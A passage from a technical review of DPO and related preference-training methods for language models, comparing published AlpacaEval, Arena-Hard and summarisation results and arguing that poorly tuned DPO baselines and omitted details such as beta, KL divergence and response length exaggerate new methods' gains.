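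HyPO also weakens the regularisation on the pairs it changes. To express a 75% preference in the example, DPO needs a margin of 22 and HyPO needs 82, which ordinary DPO would aim for at a beta of about 0.013. Even with a reference model already trained with SimPO, HyPO would change about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Part of its gain may therefore come from a lower effective beta, and comparing HyPO with DPO at a beta of 0.01 would help to settle this.

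Length also complicates the comparison. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a response 50 tokens longer than another has a log-probability about 35 lower. The reference model may therefore assign a higher log-probability to a rejected response only because it is shorter. Without a correction for length, HyPO would train the policy to overcome that difference.

#### Updating the reference during training

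TR-DPO (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) updates the reference model during training. One version replaces it with the current policy at regular intervals, and the other gradually blends the policy's weights into it.

If training reaches the optimum, replacing the reference model with the trained model and repeating has the same effect as lowering beta. Each round multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by exp(r/β), before rescaling, where r is the response's reward. Two rounds with the same reward multiply it by exp(2r/β), the same as one round with half the beta. Ten rounds at a beta of 0.05 equal one at 0.005. Actual runs stop well short of the optimum, but the penalty still restarts at zero after each replacement, so it no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

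Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On Anthropic's dialogue data, both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO, and neither matched ε-DPO at the same KL divergence. On AlpacaEval 2, the replacement version raised the Llama model's raw win rate by 9.3 points over DPO, but its length-corrected win rate by only 2.5. Longer answers probably explain much of the difference, as they did in ordinary DPO runs with a small beta.

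### Gains over a better fixed beta

Several of these methods have scores on the same benchmark, which makes the comparisons look more exact than they are. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with ranges where published scores for the same method differ:

| Method | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.3 to 26.8 | 40.2 to 40.4 |
| β-DPO | 23.6 | 43.4 |
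| TR-DPO | – | 42.8 to 43.5 |
| SimPO | 28.5 to 32.1 | 44.4 to 44.7 |
| ε-DPO | 35.6 | 46.4 |
| SimPER | 37.8 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Reported DPO scores on the Mistral model differ by 6.5 points, more than twice β-DPO's reported gain. Wu and colleagues found that β-DPO beat their own DPO run by 2.6 points, but Liao and colleagues list the same β-DPO score 3.2 points below DPO. The Llama scores agree much more closely, so they are the safer guide. On Llama, the methods that keep DPO's loss and adapt beta gain about 3 to 6 points.

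Changing the fixed beta can have a larger effect. In the Apertus search, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points, and in Kruzhilov's six-epoch runs, raising beta from 0.01 to 0.02 added 14 points. These runs used different models and training schedules, so the figures can't be subtracted from the gains in the table, but they show how much a poorly chosen beta for the DPO baseline can add to a new method's apparent benefit. Liao and colleagues list 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as the search range for DPO. If the best value in such a range is the lowest one tested, an even lower beta might have done better.

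ε-DPO has the strongest case for offering more than a lower beta. In the Apertus search, lowering the fixed beta improved chat but harmed instruction following and, at 0.01, reasoning. On six other benchmarks that Liao and colleagues report, including tests of both abilities, ε-DPO scored higher than DPO on every one, with both the Mistral and the Llama model. Most of the differences were under one point, but none showed the trade-off that came with a lower fixed beta.

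## Comparing other methods with a DPO baseline

Researchers compare most new methods for training on preference pairs with DPO, and the reported gain depends on how well they tuned DPO. When they search for good settings for both methods, many of the differences shrink and some reverse.

### Why DPO is the usual comparator

DPO takes little compute and is easy to repeat, because it needs no reward model and generates no text during training. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters in about two and a half hours on four GPUs. The training code is public, and so are standard datasets such as UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs.

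DPO also adds only one setting, beta, to those of ordinary fine-tuning. This makes it practical to search over beta, but also tempting to keep the default.

### How a fixed beta distorts a comparison

Suppose DPO wins 27% of comparisons at a beta of 0.01, 25% at 0.05 and 22% at 0.1. A new method has its own setting, and three values of it give the same three win rates. Researchers who try all three values for the new method but run DPO only at 0.1 will report 27% against 22%. The two methods are equally good, and the five-point gap comes entirely from tuning only the new one.

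Searching over settings for only one method favours that method even when the setting makes no difference, because training runs vary by chance. If the win rates of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs beats a single run by an average of 1.2 points.

Small gains over DPO are hard to interpret. One example is the gain from GANPO, Jiang and colleagues' own method, which adds a second penalty to DPO. A small network learns to distinguish the policy's internal representations of a response from the reference model's, and the policy is trained to make them hard to distinguish. The researchers ran DPO with and without this penalty for one epoch at a beta of 0.1. The penalty raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.8% to 29.7% with the Gemma model, and from 32.3% to 33.9% with a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters. Response length barely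 changed, and training took 4% to 5% longer.

This comparison fairly tests what the penalty adds at a beta of 0.1, but it doesn't show whether GANPO beats a well-tuned DPO. GANPO also produced larger margins than DPO, as a lower beta would, so the natural control is DPO at several lower betas. Other teams have reported about 40% for DPO on a Llama 3 model of the same size. Different training pairs may explain much of the gap between that result and the DPO baseline here, but the gap is several times larger than GANPO's gain.

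### Eight methods after tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight offline methods separately. Every run in the main comparison started from a fine-tuned model and lasted one epoch, with batches of 128 pairs. They tried at least six betas for each method and, in most cases, four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. DPO's betas ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. All the experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

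Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no beta and combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training in a single stage. Both score a response by its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is its length-normalised probability, and neither uses a reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the fine-tuning into a separate stage and multiplied the log-odds by a beta.

These changes made a large difference to the comparison with DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the original version of ORPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8%, against 23.4% for DPO. Adding a separate fine-tuning stage raised ORPO's rate to 24.1%. On Reddit summaries, tuning the new beta raised ASFT's win rate from about 44% to 87%. Unfair comparisons usually put DPO at a disadvantage, but here a comparison with the original versions would have given DPO a large lead that came mostly from the set-up.

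The table gives each method's best result in four of the settings. The summary scores are win rates against reference summaries, the chat scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics scores are average success rates on six benchmarks, all in per cent:

| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
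| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On summaries, seven of the eight methods fall within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 test posts, a win rate of 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so these differences are too small to rank the seven reliably. On chat with the 3B model, all eight fall within 1.1 points.

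Even where the gaps are wider, the order depends on whether researchers compare each method's best run or the average of its best three. With the 8B model, ORPO has the best single run, but its three best runs average 25.7%, the lowest among the top four methods. DPO's three best average 26.2% and IPO's 27.1%. A method that performs best at only one combination of settings is less useful to someone who cannot run a full search.

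#### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Methods with pairwise losses still outperformed those with pointwise losses after tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four have pointwise losses, which push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. With the 8B Llama model, the pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2, and each beat every pointwise method. The same separation appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and on mathematics with the 14B Qwen model.

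Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. With the 8B Llama model, dividing them into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest gap of the 70 on each of four chat measures, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The test assumes the methods are unrelated, but several share most of their loss function, so the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

Search size doesn't explain the gap. Each chat score is the best result from a grid search, chosen on the benchmark itself, which favours methods with more attempts. But on the 8B model, the search covered 36 combinations of beta and learning rate for NCA, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO.

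Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Suppose beta is 1, the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3. A pairwise logistic loss gives the pair a weight of only 0.12, because the chosen response already scores 2 higher. ASFT's loss gives almost no weight to the chosen response but pushes the rejected one down with a weight of 0.95, because a score of 3 is high in absolute terms.

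Their experiments with tiny networks are consistent with this explanation. The two kinds of loss did about equally well when the network was too small to learn the task or large enough to learn it easily, and the pairwise losses did better at sizes in between. A pairwise loss is unaffected by any change that shifts both scores by the same amount. This freedom can help, but it also lets DPO lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

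#### Quality against KL divergence

The researchers also plotted win rate against KL divergence, using the best learning rate at each beta. With the 8B model, the pairwise methods reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals overlapped. With the 3B model, the two groups were indistinguishable on both chat and summaries. The methods that score responses by their odds did not start near zero KL divergence even at a high beta, because nothing in their loss keeps them close to the reference model.

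The best beta for DPO varied more than thirtyfold across the six settings. It was 0.05 on summaries and between 0.003 and 0.01 on chat. On mathematics, it was 0.1 for the 7B Qwen model and 0.05 for the 14B model. A fixed beta of 0.05 would have matched the best value in two of the six settings. Even this search may have understated DPO's performance, because the best learning rate was the highest one tried in both Llama chat settings and the lowest one tried for the Mistral and 14B Qwen models.

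### Pre-DPO and its two-stage search

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tuned DPO's beta and learning rate in two stages instead of running a full grid. They first fixed the learning rate at 0.0000006 and tried seven betas: 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They then tried four other learning rates with each of the two best betas. This takes 15 runs, compared with 35 for the full grid. However, the best beta depends on the learning rate, so the first stage can discard a beta that would have performed best at another rate.

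Pre-DPO trains twice. The first run, with DPO or SimPO, produces a model that serves as the reference for the second run, which starts again from the original policy and uses the same pairs. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 in ordinary DPO, but in Pre-DPO the starting weight depends on the margin that the first run reached on that pair. At a beta of 0.05, a margin of 20 gives a starting weight of 0.73, and a margin of −20 gives 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model can learn and less to pairs that conflict with the rest. Some of these conflicting pairs may have wrong labels.

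The table compares tuned DPO with Pre-DPO when DPO also supplies the reference. Win rates are in per cent, with a length correction on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts:

| Starting model | Beta, DPO | Beta, Pre-DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, Pre-DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
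| Llama 3B Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 7B base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 62.9 | 68.8 |

The average gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 2.2 points, and response length grew by at most 3.4%. Because Pan and colleagues also tuned DPO's settings, this gain is more convincing than a similar gain over DPO run at a default beta.

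The Pre-DPO paper also tests whether the extra training explains the gain, by running ordinary DPO for two epochs on both Llama models. Ordinary DPO scored 11.0% and 35.2%, below Pre-DPO's 12.5% and 39.3%. The paper reports no separate hyperparameter search for the two-epoch runs, which might have needed a larger beta.

A lower effective beta is another possible explanation, but it fits only one of the four models well. As with TR-DPO's updated reference, two runs at the ideal optimum amount to one at a lower beta, whose reciprocal is the sum of the two reciprocals. For the Qwen base model, betas of 0.005 and 0.2 combine to 0.0049, almost the same as in the DPO baseline. The combined value is also within about a sixth of the baseline's for the Llama base and Qwen Instruct models. For Llama Instruct it is half the baseline's, so there weaker regularisation could account for some of the gain.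 (Real runs stop short of the optimum, so this is a rough check.)

For both base models, however, the beta chosen for DPO was the lowest in the search, so a lower value might have narrowed the gap. With the larger Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result at a beta of 0.003, which Pan and colleagues did not try.

The two studies overlap on one model, the 3B Llama base model trained on UltraFeedback. Their DPO results agree well, with best betas of 0.01 and 0.005, both at a learning rate of 0.000001, and win rates of 11.4% and 10.5%. They disagree on SimPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues measured at 10.6%, slightly below their DPO result, and Pan and colleagues at 13.1%, well above theirs. The teams used different supervised fine-tuning and chose different SimPO betas, 1 and 2.5. Tuning both methods makes a comparison fairer, but another team may still rank them differently.

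### What an offline baseline leaves out

A well-tuned DPO run is a fair baseline for other offline methods. If a new method generates responses during training, beating offline DPO may show only that training on fresh responses helps.

In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that online training reached higher peak performance than offline training, even though they tried a range of settings for the offline runs and only one fixed set for the online runs. The gap was widest on summarisation and helpfulness. Neither the variety of online responses nor the quality of offline ones convincingly explained the gap, and using larger policies or a different type of loss did not remove it. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses.

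Offline training improved when the dataset's responses were similar to those the starting policy would write. The strength of an offline DPO baseline can therefore depend on which model generated the responses. Pan and colleagues trained their two Instruct models on responses sampled from each model before training, but they trained their base models on the original UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had generated.

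#### Why iterative DPO does better

Iterative DPO first trains a separate preference model on the original pairs. In each round, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the preference model selects the best and worst, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Zhang asked how much of the benefit comes from the fresh responses and how much from the preference model.

The main experiment used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters and about 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. Offline DPO scored 63.3% and iterative DPO scored 72.7%, averaged over win rates against the fine-tuned model and against the chosen responses in the data. When the policy's own implicit reward replaced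 the separate judge, iterative DPO scored 66.8%. By this measure, fresh responses account for 3.5 points of the 9.4-point gap and the separate judge for the other 5.9.

Zhang's offline method, DP3O, uses the separate judge without generating anything. The preference model estimates how likely a judge is to prefer the chosen response in each stored pair, and DPO trains towards a mixture of that probability and the original label. If the estimate is 70% and the label has no weight, the loss is lowest at a margin of 17 when beta is 0.05, whereas an ordinary DPO label would push the margin up without limit. The table gives average win rates, in per cent, with clean labels and after flipping some of them at random:

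| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With clean labels, DP3O recovers about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO and takes 42% less time than the iterative version. A simpler variant that treats every label as 70% certain scored only 54.7%, so DP3O's gain depends on the differences between pairs as well as on limiting the margin.

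Iterative DPO collapsed when 45% of the labels were flipped. Its preference model had learned little from the noisy pairs, and each round trained the policy on that model's mistakes as if they were certain. Offline DPO is the safer baseline when labels are this unreliable.

To test why a separate preference model might learn preferences better than DPO, Zhang also trained both on random labels for three epochs. DPO memorised the labels at betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, while the preference model's accuracy stayed close to chance. This supports the view that repeated passes let DPO fit labelling errors. Separate models can still overfit, as Ouyang and colleagues' reward model did after a single epoch.

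The main experiment used a beta of 0.05 and one epoch for every method, so the DPO baseline was not tuned. With batches of 64, one epoch is about 74 steps, and DPO may have stopped too early. A lower beta or a second epoch might have raised its score. The best beta for one pass over stored pairs may also differ from the best beta for three rounds on new pairs. The results are good evidence that a separate judge helps at these settings, but the exact split of the gap could change with tuning.

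### What a baseline report should contain

To judge a DPO baseline, a reader needs to know the beta, learning rate, number of epochs, batch size, rule for choosing a checkpoint, number of seeds, KL divergence and response length. Omitting any of these can hide a problem that has already occurred in published experiments.

A report should give the chosen beta and learning rate, along with the ranges searched. Pan and colleagues published their range, so readers can see that two of their four DPO baselines ended at its lower limit. The two settings should be considered together, as the Apertus search showed.

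Extra epochs hurt DPO badly in Huang and colleagues' Reddit experiment, but the number of epochs is a poor measure of the amount of training unless the batch size and number of pairs are also known. With batches of 64, one epoch was about 74 steps for Zhang and about 1,450 for Huang and colleagues.

In Barla and colleagues' runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss selected the wrong one, and choosing by win rate on the final test prompts inflates the score. Researchers should therefore report which measure and prompts they used to choose checkpoints, and apply the same rule to both methods.

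At a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, Huang and colleagues' DPO win rate had a standard error of 2.1 points even after averaging three seeds. GANPO's gains over DPO, at 1.5 and 1.9 points, are smaller than that standard error. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the error does not carry over exactly, but confirming a gain of this size requires several training runs per method.

Held-out loss does not measure how far a policy has moved from the reference model, as Kruzhilov's runs showed. Without the KL divergence, a reader can't tell whether a new method performs better at the same distance or moves further, as DPO would at a lower beta. A curve over several betas is more informative than a single point because it lets readers compare the methods at equal distance.

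Most of TR-DPO's lead over DPO on a Llama model disappeared after a correction for response length. A report should give the average response length for both methods, along with raw and length-corrected win rates where the benchmark provides them.

Few teams have 651 GPU-days for a comparison, but Pan and colleagues searched seven betas and several learning rates for one model in just 15 runs. A team with enough compute for only five runs of its new method can still give DPO five runs, varying beta and the learning rate, and report all ten.
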